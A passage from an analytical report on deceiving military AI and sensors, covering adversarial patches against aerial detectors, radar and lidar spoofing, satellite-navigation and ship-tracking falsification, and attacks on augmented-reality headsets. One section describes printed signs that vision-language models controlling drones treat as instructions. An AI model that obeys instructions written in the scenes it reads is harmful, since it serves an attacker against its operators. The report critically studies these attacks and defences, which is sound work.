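The pattern barely affected the detectors. Even with the wider range of colours, its largest net effect on any of them was 2.6 points. The large figure for DeepLabv3 is less alarming than it looks, because that model found only 27% of the vehicles in the clean pictures. The CLIPSeg results show why the controls matter, since an ordinary cargo marking defeated that model about a third of the time.

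For the physical trial, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without the decal. They matched the scale so that the pictures resembled aerial views, and 21 pairs corresponded to heights within the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 clean pictures and in all 21 with the decal. With no successes in n trials, the standard 95% upper limit on the true success rate is

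p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which for 21 trials gives 0.133. The simulated success rate for near-vertical views was 0.121, so the printed trial can't rule out that the decal works exactly as well as it did in simulation. If the true rate were 0.121, about one trial in fifteen of this size would still produce no successes.

The limit may also be too low. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, each photographed in three kinds of light, and pictures from one position aren't independent. If each position counts as one observation, the limit rises to about 0.35. The paper doesn't say which model the 0.121 belongs to. The physical trial used RetinaNet, whose overall simulated failure rate was about 0.05. At that rate, a third of trials of 21 pairs would produce no successes.

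The trial did produce one success, in a picture whose equivalent height was below the simulated range. Shrestha and colleagues excluded it because of its height, not its outcome, which is reasonable, but it fits the simulated result that the pattern works better close up. They estimate that a proper test would need about a hundred pairs. It would also need full-sized vehicles, because a toy on a driveway lacks a real truck's surface finish and isn't photographed through 50 metres of air.

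For these reasons, the null result from physical tests is weak evidence that detectors are safe. The simulated result for detectors is stronger, but it applies only to a roof decal that has to look like plausible cargo markings and fool two different models at once. An attacker who covers the whole vehicle has more surface to use. On a 1:24 model car, the camouflage by Lou and colleagues cut YOLOv3's average precision from 0.91 to 0.28. They had no plain control, but one of the rival patterns they tested only reduced it to 0.83, which suggests that strange paint alone doesn't make a car hard to detect. Their camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the model, equivalent to 5–12 metres from a real car. Most surveillance drones fly farther away than that, but attack drones do get that close.

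### Why earlier outdoor trials disagreed

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that patches can work on real cars. The team had full knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead pictures of cars. They put printed patterns on car roofs or on the ground around the cars, then filmed from a building at 40 metres and a drone at 60 metres. The detector's average scores fell by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern.

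A lower score doesn't always hide a car. A score of 0.9 drops to 0.18 in the best of these results and to about 0.67 in the worst, where a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still report the car. Du and colleagues tested random patterns digitally but didn't film cars carrying them. In pictures of the car park, the random patterns cut scores by 51% on average. In the outdoor trial at the same car park, the computed patterns cut the scores of the three cars by 25%, 49% and 79%. Digital and outdoor figures aren't strictly comparable, but the two smaller cuts may reflect little more than the effect of covering a roof.

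*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports the same outdoor figures as Du and colleagues and credits them in its results table, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless cite it as independent evidence of a gap between digital and physical results. Its new results come from digital tests, in which the detector had a mean average precision of 56% on clean pictures. A random pattern on the roof reduced this to 20% and a computed one to 6%, so the random pattern accounts for nearly three quarters of the drop. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed pattern, but their figures for roof patches don't support this.

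Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They drove a Jeep around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). Their patches worked well when pasted digitally into pictures, even pictures of the same desert. But in the drone's 22 video sequences, some with printed patches in the scene and some without, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The same printed patches still produced false detections in close-up phone photographs, which rules out a simple printing error.

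The difference in scale is the most likely explanation. A patch that covers 160 by 160 pixels of a satellite picture corresponds to a square 48 metres wide on the ground, while the printed version was 1.2 metres wide. Even in a digital test, shrinking the patch to about 90% of its size removed the effect. The trial also put the attacker at a disadvantage because only one patch was designed with any expectation over transformation. In addition, the method produces false detections on the patch itself, so it was poorly suited to hiding the Jeep that carried it.

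The RAND report by Zhang and colleagues, which has most of the same authors, apparently describes the same trial but is a little less negative. It reports that at about 100 feet (30 metres) the patches made the software split the Jeep into two objects, and that this effect disappeared at greater heights. The accounts may differ because they define success differently. Hartnett and colleagues were looking for false detections on the patch and missed objects around it, and splitting the Jeep into two objects fits neither category.

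The trials' results are more consistent when grouped by height. Patches have shown some effect at up to about 60 metres when the attacker knew the model, and little or none from further away. RAND considered aircraft flying much higher, at 25,000 feet, and concluded that a patch might have to be as large as a football field. Its finding that patches are less of a risk than academic research implies is well supported for that kind of surveillance, but it is much less informative about small drones over a front line.

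Zhang and colleagues also argue that patches work poorly against video. If a patch defeats the detector in 99% of frames, a camera that records 30 frames a second will still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, and they think clever software could build a track from those detections. Their argument may be too optimistic, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the vehicle may go undetected for much longer.

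Their most practical objection is that cheaper methods exist. A net hides a truck from people as well as from software, and it works whatever model the enemy uses. In 2020, a team of military researchers led by Richard den Hollander, working with the Dutch research organisation TNO, argued in favour of patches. They said that large assets such as aircraft are hard to cover with nets, whereas a patch on a small part of an aircraft might hide all of it from a detector. The patches worked in digital pictures, but Du and colleagues note that the team never printed them and filmed them from the air. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the team too found that the effect weakened as the patch got further away.

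In similar work on ships in 2019 and 2020, also digital, Norway's defence research establishment, FFI, added computed patterns to pictures of frigates and got a classifier to label them as civilian vessels. The effect weakened when the researchers degraded the patterns to imitate real conditions, though less so for patterns designed to withstand such damage. The classifier only separated warships from civilian ships, so the only mistake it could make about a frigate was to label it civilian. A detector can also miss the ship altogether, so the result may not apply to detectors. In a separate study, patches hid boats but never caused them to be labelled as harmless.

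### Attacks on radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a detailed picture of the ground by combining radar echoes that an aircraft or satellite records along its path. It works at night and through cloud. Paint has little effect on the image, so an attacker has to change the echoes.

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (April 2026), Zhang, Qin and Wang computed a pattern to mislead ship detection in radar images. The pattern darkens parts of each ship, whereas earlier attacks pasted a conspicuous block into the image. On 100 test images, the share of ships that the detector missed rose from 4% to 41%, and false alarms rose from 0.04 to about 1 per image. The pattern also worked on versions of the YOLO object detector that they hadn't used to compute it.

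The experiment was entirely digital. The three researchers subtracted the pattern from finished pictures and used the true labels to place it exactly on each ship, but they placed the rival patterns at random, which makes their own method look better by comparison. They suggest that a jammer could produce the same effect by sending signals that combine with the real echoes, but they did not generate or transmit one. To darken a chosen part of a ship, such a signal would have to cancel that part's echo, which requires precise timing and knowledge of the radar's movement. As the RAND report points out, anyone who can control a radar's echoes that well could also fool human analysts, and so would have no reason to use a pattern that fools only software.

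RAND simulated a much cheaper method that uses small metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots in a radar picture. Reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After retraining on pictures with reflectors, the detector recovered to 56%. An analyst would also know from the bright spots where to look.

### Text that a model takes as an instruction

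The attacks described so far need a computed pattern. Vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and answer in words, can also be misled by ordinary writing. In 2021 OpenAI reported that CLIP, an early model that matches pictures with text, labelled an apple as an iPod when a handwritten note with the word "iPod" was stuck to it.

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that a model may treat text in a scene as an instruction. In *CHAI* (2025), Luis Burbano and colleagues put misleading signs in front of models that controlled simulated drones and cars, as well as a small real vehicle, and the signs changed the models' decisions. This can happen because a vision-language model processes the operator's request and the words in the picture together, with no reliable way to tell which words come from someone entitled to give orders. If an army used such a model to describe drone footage,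 a sign on a roof could in principle lead it to report that the building was empty.

Written commands avoid several of the obstacles that patches face. Words keep their meaning when their colours fade, and a sign that one model can read will probably be legible to another. The camera still has to be close enough to resolve the letters. The attack also doesn't work on conventional detectors such as YOLO, which draw boxes around objects and don't follow instructions. A person can easily recognise a written command as a trick, unlike a computed pattern, but only if they look at the picture as well as the model's description of it.

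## Forged signals and false reports

Decoys and patches need a physical object in front of the sensor, but forged signals and false reports do not. False reports bypass the sensor altogether. A forged signal needs only a transmitter, because a receiver measures the energy that reaches it, not what produced that energy. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), a study of attacks on self-driving cars, points out that forged and genuine signals share the same physical channel, so the sensor accepts both.

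### Radar echoes without an object

A radar pulse travels to the object and back, so the range is half the echo's delay multiplied by c, the speed of light. An adversary's transmitter, which may sit on a decoy such as MALD, can record the pulse, wait, and send back a copy. If the copy arrives later than a real echo would by a time Δt, the object seems farther away by

range error = c × Δt / 2

A radar pulse travels 300 metres in a microsecond, but that distance covers the trip out and back, so each microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the measured range. If an aircraft 10 km away sends back a copy of the pulse with a delay of 20 microseconds, the radar shows a contact at 13 km. The aircraft's own echo still appears at 10 km unless something hides it.

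A delay can only make a false target appear farther away than the transmitter. To make one appear closer, the transmitter has to predict the next pulse and send a false echo before that pulse arrives. This is possible if the radar keeps sending the same pulse at regular intervals.

A convincing false track also needs the right direction, speed and strength. The copy comes from wherever the transmitter is, so false targets normally lie along one line of sight, and several contacts on the same bearing are suspicious. Speed is harder to fake because the radar can measure it both from the change in range and from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes. If the delay grows by one microsecond every second, the false target appears to retreat at 150 metres per second, and the copy's frequency must shift by the matching amount. A real echo becomes 16 times as strong when the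 distance halves, but a signal that the adversary transmits at constant power becomes only four times as strong.

Good deception equipment can get all of this right, at least for one radar. The radar's operator can respond by unpredictably changing the frequency, timing or internal pattern of each pulse. The radar then compares every return with the pulse it has just sent, and a stored copy of an earlier pulse doesn't match. This largely rules out false targets that are closer than the transmitter. But a transmitter that copies each new pulse and returns it straight away still produces a match, so a match doesn't prove that an echo came from a real object.

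### What lidar research shows

Armed forces publish little about how well their radars resist such copies. Public evidence is better for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, because researchers can buy the sensors used in self-driving cars and attack them. Lidar uses the same range formula on a smaller scale, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 cm.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured attacks on nine lidars. Newer models vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, which worked well against attempts to create false objects, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*. Attacks that hid real objects succeeded against both old and new models by flooding the receiver with laser pulses until the real echo was lost among them. *Neural Reconstruction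 of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the resulting picture as close to random noise. Someone looking at the raw points would probably notice that something was wrong, but an operator who sees only the detector's boxes might not realise that a pedestrian was missing.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, present a chip designed to resist this attack. The lidar sends pulses in pairs and randomly varies both the interval between them and the ratio of their strengths. It accepts a returning pair only if

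|measured interval − sent interval| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are small tolerances. The ratio survives the journey because both pulses hit the same target and lose the same proportion of their energy. Checking the interval alone isn't enough, because a flood contains so many pulses that some pairs match by chance.

Under attack, the lidar measured none of the points correctly without the check. With it, the lidar measured 73% correctly, and a pedestrian 40 metres away reappeared. But the team worked indoors and applied the check afterwards to recordings from two scans at different laser powers, so the chip has not yet run the check live. They also tested only the flooding attack. An attacker who relayed the lidar's own pulses would copy the interval and the ratio too, and Nonaka and colleagues accept that this would need another defence. Radar that varies its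 waveform is also still vulnerable to relayed pulses.

### A correct detection in the wrong place

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals travel one way, so a timing error of one microsecond changes a measured distance by 300 metres. To move the calculated position, a forger has to change the timings relative to one another, because delaying every signal equally would only shift the receiver's clock. The real signals are very weak after travelling about 20,000 km, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that a spoofer imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that a forger can't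 create, but many cheap drones rely on civilian ones.

A drone locates a target by adding two quantities:

target position = drone's position + measured offset from the drone

Suppose a drone correctly finds a truck 300 metres to its north and gives it a score of 0.95. If spoofing has moved the drone's calculated position 400 metres east, the truck appears on the map 400 metres east of where it is. The error doesn't show in the picture or the score, and a better detector wouldn't reduce it.

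Using more drones may not help either. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) examines an attack that shifts the positions of a whole group of drones by the same amount. Their positions relative to one another stay correct, so the drones can't detect the shift by comparing positions, and all of them would put the truck in the same wrong place. In a simulation with eight drones, giving some of them a trusted reference that doesn't depend on satellites cut the error of the others from about 10 metres to 0.39 metres.

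Other radio signals could serve as a reference. Scientific American reports that Zak Kassas's laboratory at Ohio State University drove a vehicle nearly five kilometres through the Mojave Desert during deliberate GPS jamming and tracked its position with an error of a couple of metres, using only signals from mobile-phone masts. But that test involved jamming rather than spoofing, and an army can't rely on working phone masts near a front line.

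### Ships that report their own positions

Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists to prevent collisions. Navies and analysts also use it to decide what a radar contact might be, although it has always been a poor basis for that. Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026), an opinion article, notes that nothing in the system verifies what ships report about themselves. Crews enter the name and vessel type by hand, and Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, calls these entries unreliable in practice. Small craft don't have to carry AIS, so a missing signal isn't good evidence of bad intent.

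A false AIS track can therefore come from a spoofed navigation receiver, a dishonest crew, or somebody on land who invents a ship. In the best-known case of invented ships, AIS showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona on 4 and 5 February 2021, and the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how analysts found a technical pattern in those messages and searched a worldwide database for it. They found it in the tracks of nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels from August 2020 to July 2021.

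The analysts then compared the tracks with satellite pictures and confirmed false positions for 15 naval vessels from seven countries. One group of tracks showed the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* off Ireland with five other warships, but a satellite picture from the same day showed none of them. Other tracks showed NATO ships entering Russian waters. In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer *Defender* outside a naval base in occupied Crimea while witnesses and webcam footage placed it in Odesa. The ship did sail past Crimea a few days later, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path, so a false track then could have been dangerous. Global Fishing Watch did not establish who made the tracks or how they got into the data. Only shore stations reported them, never satellites, which suggests that someone may have fed them into the databases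 without broadcasting anything at sea.

Cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve real ships reporting false positions. The track of the tanker *Skipper*, which the US Coast Guard boarded on 10 December 2025, contains two kinds of error. On 5 July, outside interference made its reported position circle an Iranian oil terminal for about half an hour. A few hours later, according to SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026), the ship's operators probably began falsifying the position themselves. A radar satellite passed over the reported position the next morning and found no ship there, although the *Skipper* is 333 metres long. In November, the ship was reporting a position off Guyana when a photograph showed it at a Venezuelan oil terminal.

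This kind of falsification has become routine at the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair. Huesmann (2026), in *Stats Snacks*, an analysis for an association of marine insurers, counts more than 900 false voyages there between January 2025 and July 2026. Before the war with Iran began, about 45% of the port calls shown by AIS were false. After it began, false calls became less frequent, but genuine traffic fell even more, so the false share rose to 57%.

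During the war, spoofing also made many innocent ships appear in the wrong place. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 10 March 2026, AIS falsely showed vessels sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Authorities had recorded more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation across the area in 24 hours, and an EU maritime security centre told crews to rely more on radar and sight. Humphreys thinks an experienced crew could still find its own way. The greater danger is that each ship's AIS broadcasts its false position, so crews can't trust the chart to show where other ships are. Interference also happens outside wars. In January, at least seven vessels near Los Angeles reported sudden jumps in position on a night that fell within a GPS test period, according to *LA/Long Beach VTIS Records Spoofing Event in January 2026 GPS Test Window* (Inside GNSS, 2026).

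Software can find some of this in AIS data alone. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) looks for at least two ships that start within about 10 km of each other and suddenly jump to points within about 10 metres of each other. Ships can't move that way, but their reported positions can jump like this when their receivers lock on to the same forged signal. The method found repeated events in the Baltic, the Black Sea and elsewhere, but it also flagged probable data faults around Amsterdam. It can't identify who is responsible, and because it needs at least two ships, it would miss a lone tanker whose crew invents a plausible route.

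### False reports inside a command network

Units that receive a contact through a command network can rarely inspect the evidence behind it. They may also receive the same report several times by different routes and mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

Counting the same report more than once can greatly inflate the estimated probability that a target is real. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an enemy battery is in a certain wood, and a report of the battery is five times as likely if it is there as if it isn't. One report raises the probability to 36%. If the same report arrives by three routes and the fusion software treats the copies as independent, the calculated probability rises to 93%. An adversary who inserts one false track could benefit from this error without interfering with any other part of the network.

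Pictures can also be faked. In 2016, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California concluded that someone had altered satellite pictures that Russia's defence ministry published after the downing of Flight MH17. In 2021, a team led by Bo Zhao at the University of Washington used a neural network to generate aerial views of Tacoma that looked like Seattle or Beijing. Neither case shows that a military network has accepted a false picture. An army that receives pictures directly from its own satellites is harder to fool than one that collects them from the internet.

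A stolen account may be simpler to use than a forged picture, because the network treats whatever the thief enters as the real user's report. The possible damage depends on what each user is allowed to change and whether the system records those changes.

### The US Army's September 2025 memo

The US Army found serious weaknesses in both respects in an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the platform it wants to use to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril leads the project, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo that called for treating the prototype as "very high risk". Pomerleau revealed the memo in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*,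 an article for the news site Breaking Defense.

Chiulli wrote of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army hadn't assessed. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli warned that an adversary could gain lasting, undetected access.

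The memo describes what an intruder could do but doesn't report that one had got in or planted a false track. Missing logs matter for deception as well as secrecy, because if someone did enter a false track, investigators might be unable to tell which account it came from or what else that account had changed.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, replied that the memo was part of a process for sorting and mitigating vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. The headline of Collins (2025), *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, is stronger than Garciga's statement, because mitigating a risk doesn't necessarily remove it.

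The Army later expanded the system, and in July 2026 about 10,000 soldiers took part in an exercise built around it in the Mojave Desert. Officials there told reporters that security teams now scan software continuously and review every application before it enters service, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). In recent testing, monitoring tools had detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This improves on the earlier system, in which the Army couldn't see what users were doing, but the information comes from the Army and concerns software, not false reports sent from a valid account. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) found that soldiers valued the live location tracking but had fairly frequent connection problems. Some were still learning to use their tablets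 and kept whiteboard maps, which would also be hard to alter remotely.

In October Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend NGC2 to more units, starting with I Corps, which is responsible for the Pacific, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026). The Army also hired nine companies to build applications for NGC2, at a cost of $93.6 million, according to Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026). The platform already had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in July, so the Army has a lot of outside code to review.

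### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature lets a recipient check where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. To sign a picture, a drone's software first reduces it to a short string of characters called a hash, which changes completely if even one pixel changes. The software then uses a secret key to compute a signature from the hash. The matching public key lets anyone verify the signature but not produce a new one.

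A provenance record extends this to the picture's whole history. The drone signs the original picture together with the time and the drone's position. Each program that later crops or labels the picture, or combines it with others, adds a signed entry that refers to the previous one. An analyst can then trace a symbol on the map back to the picture it came from.

A signature shows which key signed the data, but it doesn't show that the scene was genuine.

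| False information | Effect of signatures |
|---|---|
| The warship tracks found in 2021 | Exposed, if the forger had no naval keys |
| The *Skipper*'s false positions | None, because the ship would sign its own false report |
| A spoofed drone's wrong position for a truck | None, because the drone signs the position it calculated |
| A satellite picture that someone altered after delivery | Exposed, if the provider signed the original |
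| A false report from a stolen account | None, until someone revokes the account's key |
| A drone's picture of an inflatable gun | None, because the picture is authentic |

A genuine picture from last week still has a valid signature, so the signed data has to include the time, and the recipient has to check it. Satellite navigation has a similar weakness. Europe's Galileo system has offered signed navigation messages since 2025, which stops a forger from inventing their content. But a forger can still shift a receiver's position by recording the real signals and retransmitting them with a delay, because the signature remains valid and only the arrival time is wrong.

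Armies also have to manage the signing keys. An enemy who captures a drone may get its key, and a unit that has lost its connection may not learn that headquarters has revoked that key. Rejecting all unsigned reports would be risky, because some may be true reports from older equipment or allied forces.

Provenance records are more useful against accidental repetition. In the example of the battery in the wood, a record showing that all three messages came from one drone would lower the probability from 93% back to 36%.

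## What false content on an augmented-reality display does to the wearer

An augmented-reality (AR) display shows a false track as a mark on the hillside in front of a soldier who may have only seconds to react, whereas a command-post map shows it as one symbol among many.

### What the headsets are for

Military AR is meant to overlay the landscape with information soldiers now look up on maps and tablets, such as the positions of friendly troops, labels on possible threats, a route to follow or drone video. The US Army's first large attempt was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). It combined a see-through display with thermal and low-light sensors, a compass and software for following the tactical situation, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E). The Army also wanted a wireless link to show a soldier's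 weapon-sight view in the display, and a radio to share data within a company.

Soldiers never received the headsets for operations. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, puts the programme's estimated cost at $1.8 billion and says that nearly 10,000 headsets will go into storage. In a separate review of weapon programmes, GAO says that soldiers found the headsets difficult to wear and no better than the equipment they already had.

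The replacement, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), is meant to combine AR, night vision, AI and command software in a headset that connects to drones and other systems. Three companies are competing for it. DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025) reported deals worth $195 million for the startup Rivet and $159 million for Anduril. Elbit America won a third contract, worth $120.5 million, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Elbit America Awarded U.S. Army Contract* (2026). Elbit America has since renamed itself Twenty-Six Defense, and in October it showed a headset called Primex (Terrill, 2026, *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech*).

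All three are still prototypes. Rivet has delivered its first 70, which are smart glasses originally designed for targeting and navigation, according to *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026). Army Rangers tried Anduril's first version in August. Anduril will now deliver 170 prototypes of a new design, with tests due to start in early 2027, and it says the Army could choose a production model in fiscal 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). Any account of how these headsets would hold up against deception in combat is therefore still a prediction.

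In daylight, a soldier looks through Anduril's redesigned glasses at the real world, so an adversary who tampered with the software could add marks but couldn't easily remove anything. For night use, the new design puts digital displays in front of the eyes, and the wearer sees video of the surroundings. An adversary who could alter that video could in principle hide a person or insert one.

### Three routes to a false display

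Suppose a headset labels a shape at the edge of a wood as an enemy vehicle, and the label is wrong.

A real object, such as an inflatable tank or a lorry with a misleading pattern on its roof, may have triggered the false label. In that case the headset is working as designed, and the adversary needs no access to it. Doug Bowman, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, described this kind of deception when he told the university that an adversary might do something "in the real world" to confuse the system or its operator. The soldier can at least look at the object, but asking a colleague may not help much if the colleague's headset runs the same model and shows the same label.

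The label may instead come from false data on the network, such as a forged position or a report from a stolen account. It can point to the far side of a hill, where nobody can check it by eye, and it reaches every headset that receives the track. Shared software could spread one false track to headsets from several manufacturers. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril secures $159 million contract* describes a common software backbone that Anduril is building on its Lattice platform for the Army's new systems. L3Harris also planned to connect a version of its night-vision goggles to Lattice, according to Janes.

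Compromised software in the headset gives an adversary the most control, but it is also the hardest route to arrange. A malicious application could draw a label with no data behind it, move or delete a true one, or deceive only one soldier. Once installed, it may not need special privileges. Wang, Yao and colleagues (*Is It Real?*, 2026) built four attacks on a consumer headset using only its standard drawing functions, without access to raw camera images. The Army still has to work out part of its defence against such attacks. GAO says the Army has moved its work on "zero trust" from IVAS to SBMC. Under zero trust, a system keeps checking users and devices instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.

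Most experiments on wearers use the software route, because researchers can draw the false content they want to test. A false label may affect a soldier in much the same way whatever its source, so these experiments are useful for all three routes. They don't measure how likely an adversary is to get a false label onto the display.

### Five kinds of effect

*CAESAR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive attacks as intentional disruptions that overload, mislead or destabilise the user of a mixed-reality system during a task. A project led by the American research institute SRI International, under a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, divides these attacks into five categories: physiology, perception, attention, status and confidence. Virginia Tech's researchers work on attention and status and explain only those two, so the descriptions of the other three below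 follow the ordinary meaning of their names.

- **Physiology** concerns the wearer's body. Lag in the picture can cause motion sickness, for example. Soldiers reported nausea from IVAS without any attacker, so they could easily mistake deliberate lag for a familiar defect.
- **Perception** concerns what the wearer sees and hears. An attacker might darken the display or shift a label from one building to the next.
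- **Attention** attacks distract the wearer with needless alarms or irrelevant highlights. Bowman's team asks people to match virtual targets while flashes and sounds distract them, and expects the distractions to slow them down.
- **Status** attacks use live data about the wearer to find a vulnerable moment. Eye tracking can reveal when someone is distracted or about to select an object. This puts nothing false on the display, but it could help an attacker decide when to do so.
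- **Confidence** concerns how far wearers trust the system or themselves. A run of obvious false alarms might lead a soldier to ignore a true one.

As with the ambiguity-increasing deceptions described earlier, several of these effects don't require the wearer to believe anything false.

### Four attacks on a consumer headset

The most detailed evidence on false objects comes from Wang and colleagues, who presented their study in August 2026 at SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security. They first asked 12 experts to invent attacks that exploit confusion between virtual and physical things. The experts produced 36 scenarios, and 29 of them fitted a scheme with two classes. If o is an object the wearer sees and π(o) is the physical object behind it, the classes are:

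- **Injection** adds an object with nothing behind it, so π(o) = ∅. It can be a copy of something already in the room or something new.
- **Overlay** changes how a real object looks. It can change the object's apparent type, so that a bin looks like a flower pot, or only its attributes, such as the brand on a shirt.

In the scenario closest to combat, an overlay changed team colours in a paintball game so that players shot their own side. The scheme has no class for deletion, because injection leaves every real object visible and an overlay keeps the number of objects the same. Yet it could be among the most dangerous errors if a friendly patrol's symbol disappeared from a soldier's display.

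The researchers then tested one attack of each kind on an Apple Vision Pro, which shows the wearer's surroundings as live video. They recruited 26 people through a university mailing list, and 19 of them had used such technology five times or fewer. Participants believed they were evaluating helpful applications, and each spent about 25 minutes on the tasks.

| Task | False content | What participants did |
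|---|---|---|
| Building with blocks | Copies of three blocks, which started an advert when touched | All 26 touched a copy; 22 (85%) mistook at least one for a real block |
| Tidying a desk | Flowers on a bin, pens in a cup, fruit in a file tray | 22 (85%) gave up on the bin, 17 (65%) on the cup and 7 (27%) on the tray |
| Shopping | Logos, pictures and slogans on otherwise identical products | The false features influenced 22 or 23 people (85–88%) in each choice |
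| Walking between tasks | A wet-floor sign, a folding table and a stack of boxes | 23 (88%) walked around at least one; only 3 (12%) took the obstacles for real |

The attacks were less reliable than the 85% to 100% success rates Wang and colleagues report suggest. The 100% includes four people who touched a copied block only out of curiosity or to check it. The 85% for the desk task applies only to the bin, and across all three disguised objects, participants gave up in 46 of 78 cases (59%).

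The shopping figures are also hard to interpret. The two products in each pair were physically identical, so people had little to choose by except the false features and the price. The attack was designed to sell the more expensive item, but only 19 of the 22 people influenced by the T-shirt logos preferred the shirt it promoted. No one spent real money, either.

The obstacle result is the most relevant to soldiers. The paper's introduction states that 88% of participants detoured around obstacles they recognised as virtual. But in its results, three of the 23 people who detoured thought the obstacles were real, so the correct figure is 20 of 26, or 77%. One participant worried that a virtual object might be hiding something real, and others thought a detour took so little effort that they might as well make one. Both reasons are sensible for someone who can see the room only through cameras.

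Recognising a fake could also lead people to dismiss something real. Eleven participants noticed that the flowers on the bin were virtual, decided that the whole flower pot was fake, and never considered that there might be a real object underneath. Similarly, in one of the experts' scenarios, an attacker adds virtual flames to a room that is really on fire, and the wearer dismisses all the flames as virtual. An adversary might therefore sometimes want a soldier to spot a fake, such as an obviously false label on a real vehicle, because the soldier may then dismiss the vehicle along with the label.

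The evidence is weak for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the most successful attacks were also the hardest to detect. In questionnaires, participants rated the shopping and walking tasks as more plausible than the other two, at about 5.5 against 4.3 out of 7, and easier to use. But the attacks' main success rates hardly differed once participants who touched the blocks out of curiosity are excluded, and most people recognised the obstacles as virtual. The ratings show that the attacks in the shopping and walking tasks disturbed people less, not that people failed to notice them.

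### Why nobody suspected an attacker

No participant first explained the strange events as an attack. In the block task, seven people blamed a bug, seven correctly thought the adverts were part of the experiment, and two took them for some kind of commercial arrangement. These counts cover only 16 of the 26 participants. Wang and colleagues accept that their cover story may have encouraged innocent explanations, and volunteers trying out an application in a university room have little reason to suspect an attack.

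The sample is also small. None of the 26 people was suspicious, but by the formula used earlier for the decal trial, the true rate of suspicion in the same situation could be as high as 11%.

Earlier work suggests the same, however. In 2023 Kaiming Cheng and three colleagues at the University of Washington tested what they called perceptual manipulation attacks on 21 people in mixed reality. The attacks interfered with what participants saw and heard and with their awareness of their surroundings. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the attacks slowed participants' reactions, and participants blamed the anomalies on malfunctions.

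SwitchAR, a 2025 study by Jonas Wombacher, Zhipeng Li and Jan Gugenheimer, switched 20 people's entire view from the headset's live video to a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene made from photographs, and nobody noticed spontaneously. People who know that a switch is possible might do better. The result matters most for digital night vision, where the wearer also depends on video. An adversary would need control of the headset and an accurate model of the ground in front of the soldier to repeat this on a battlefield, which is much harder than adding one false label.

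### A test of delay

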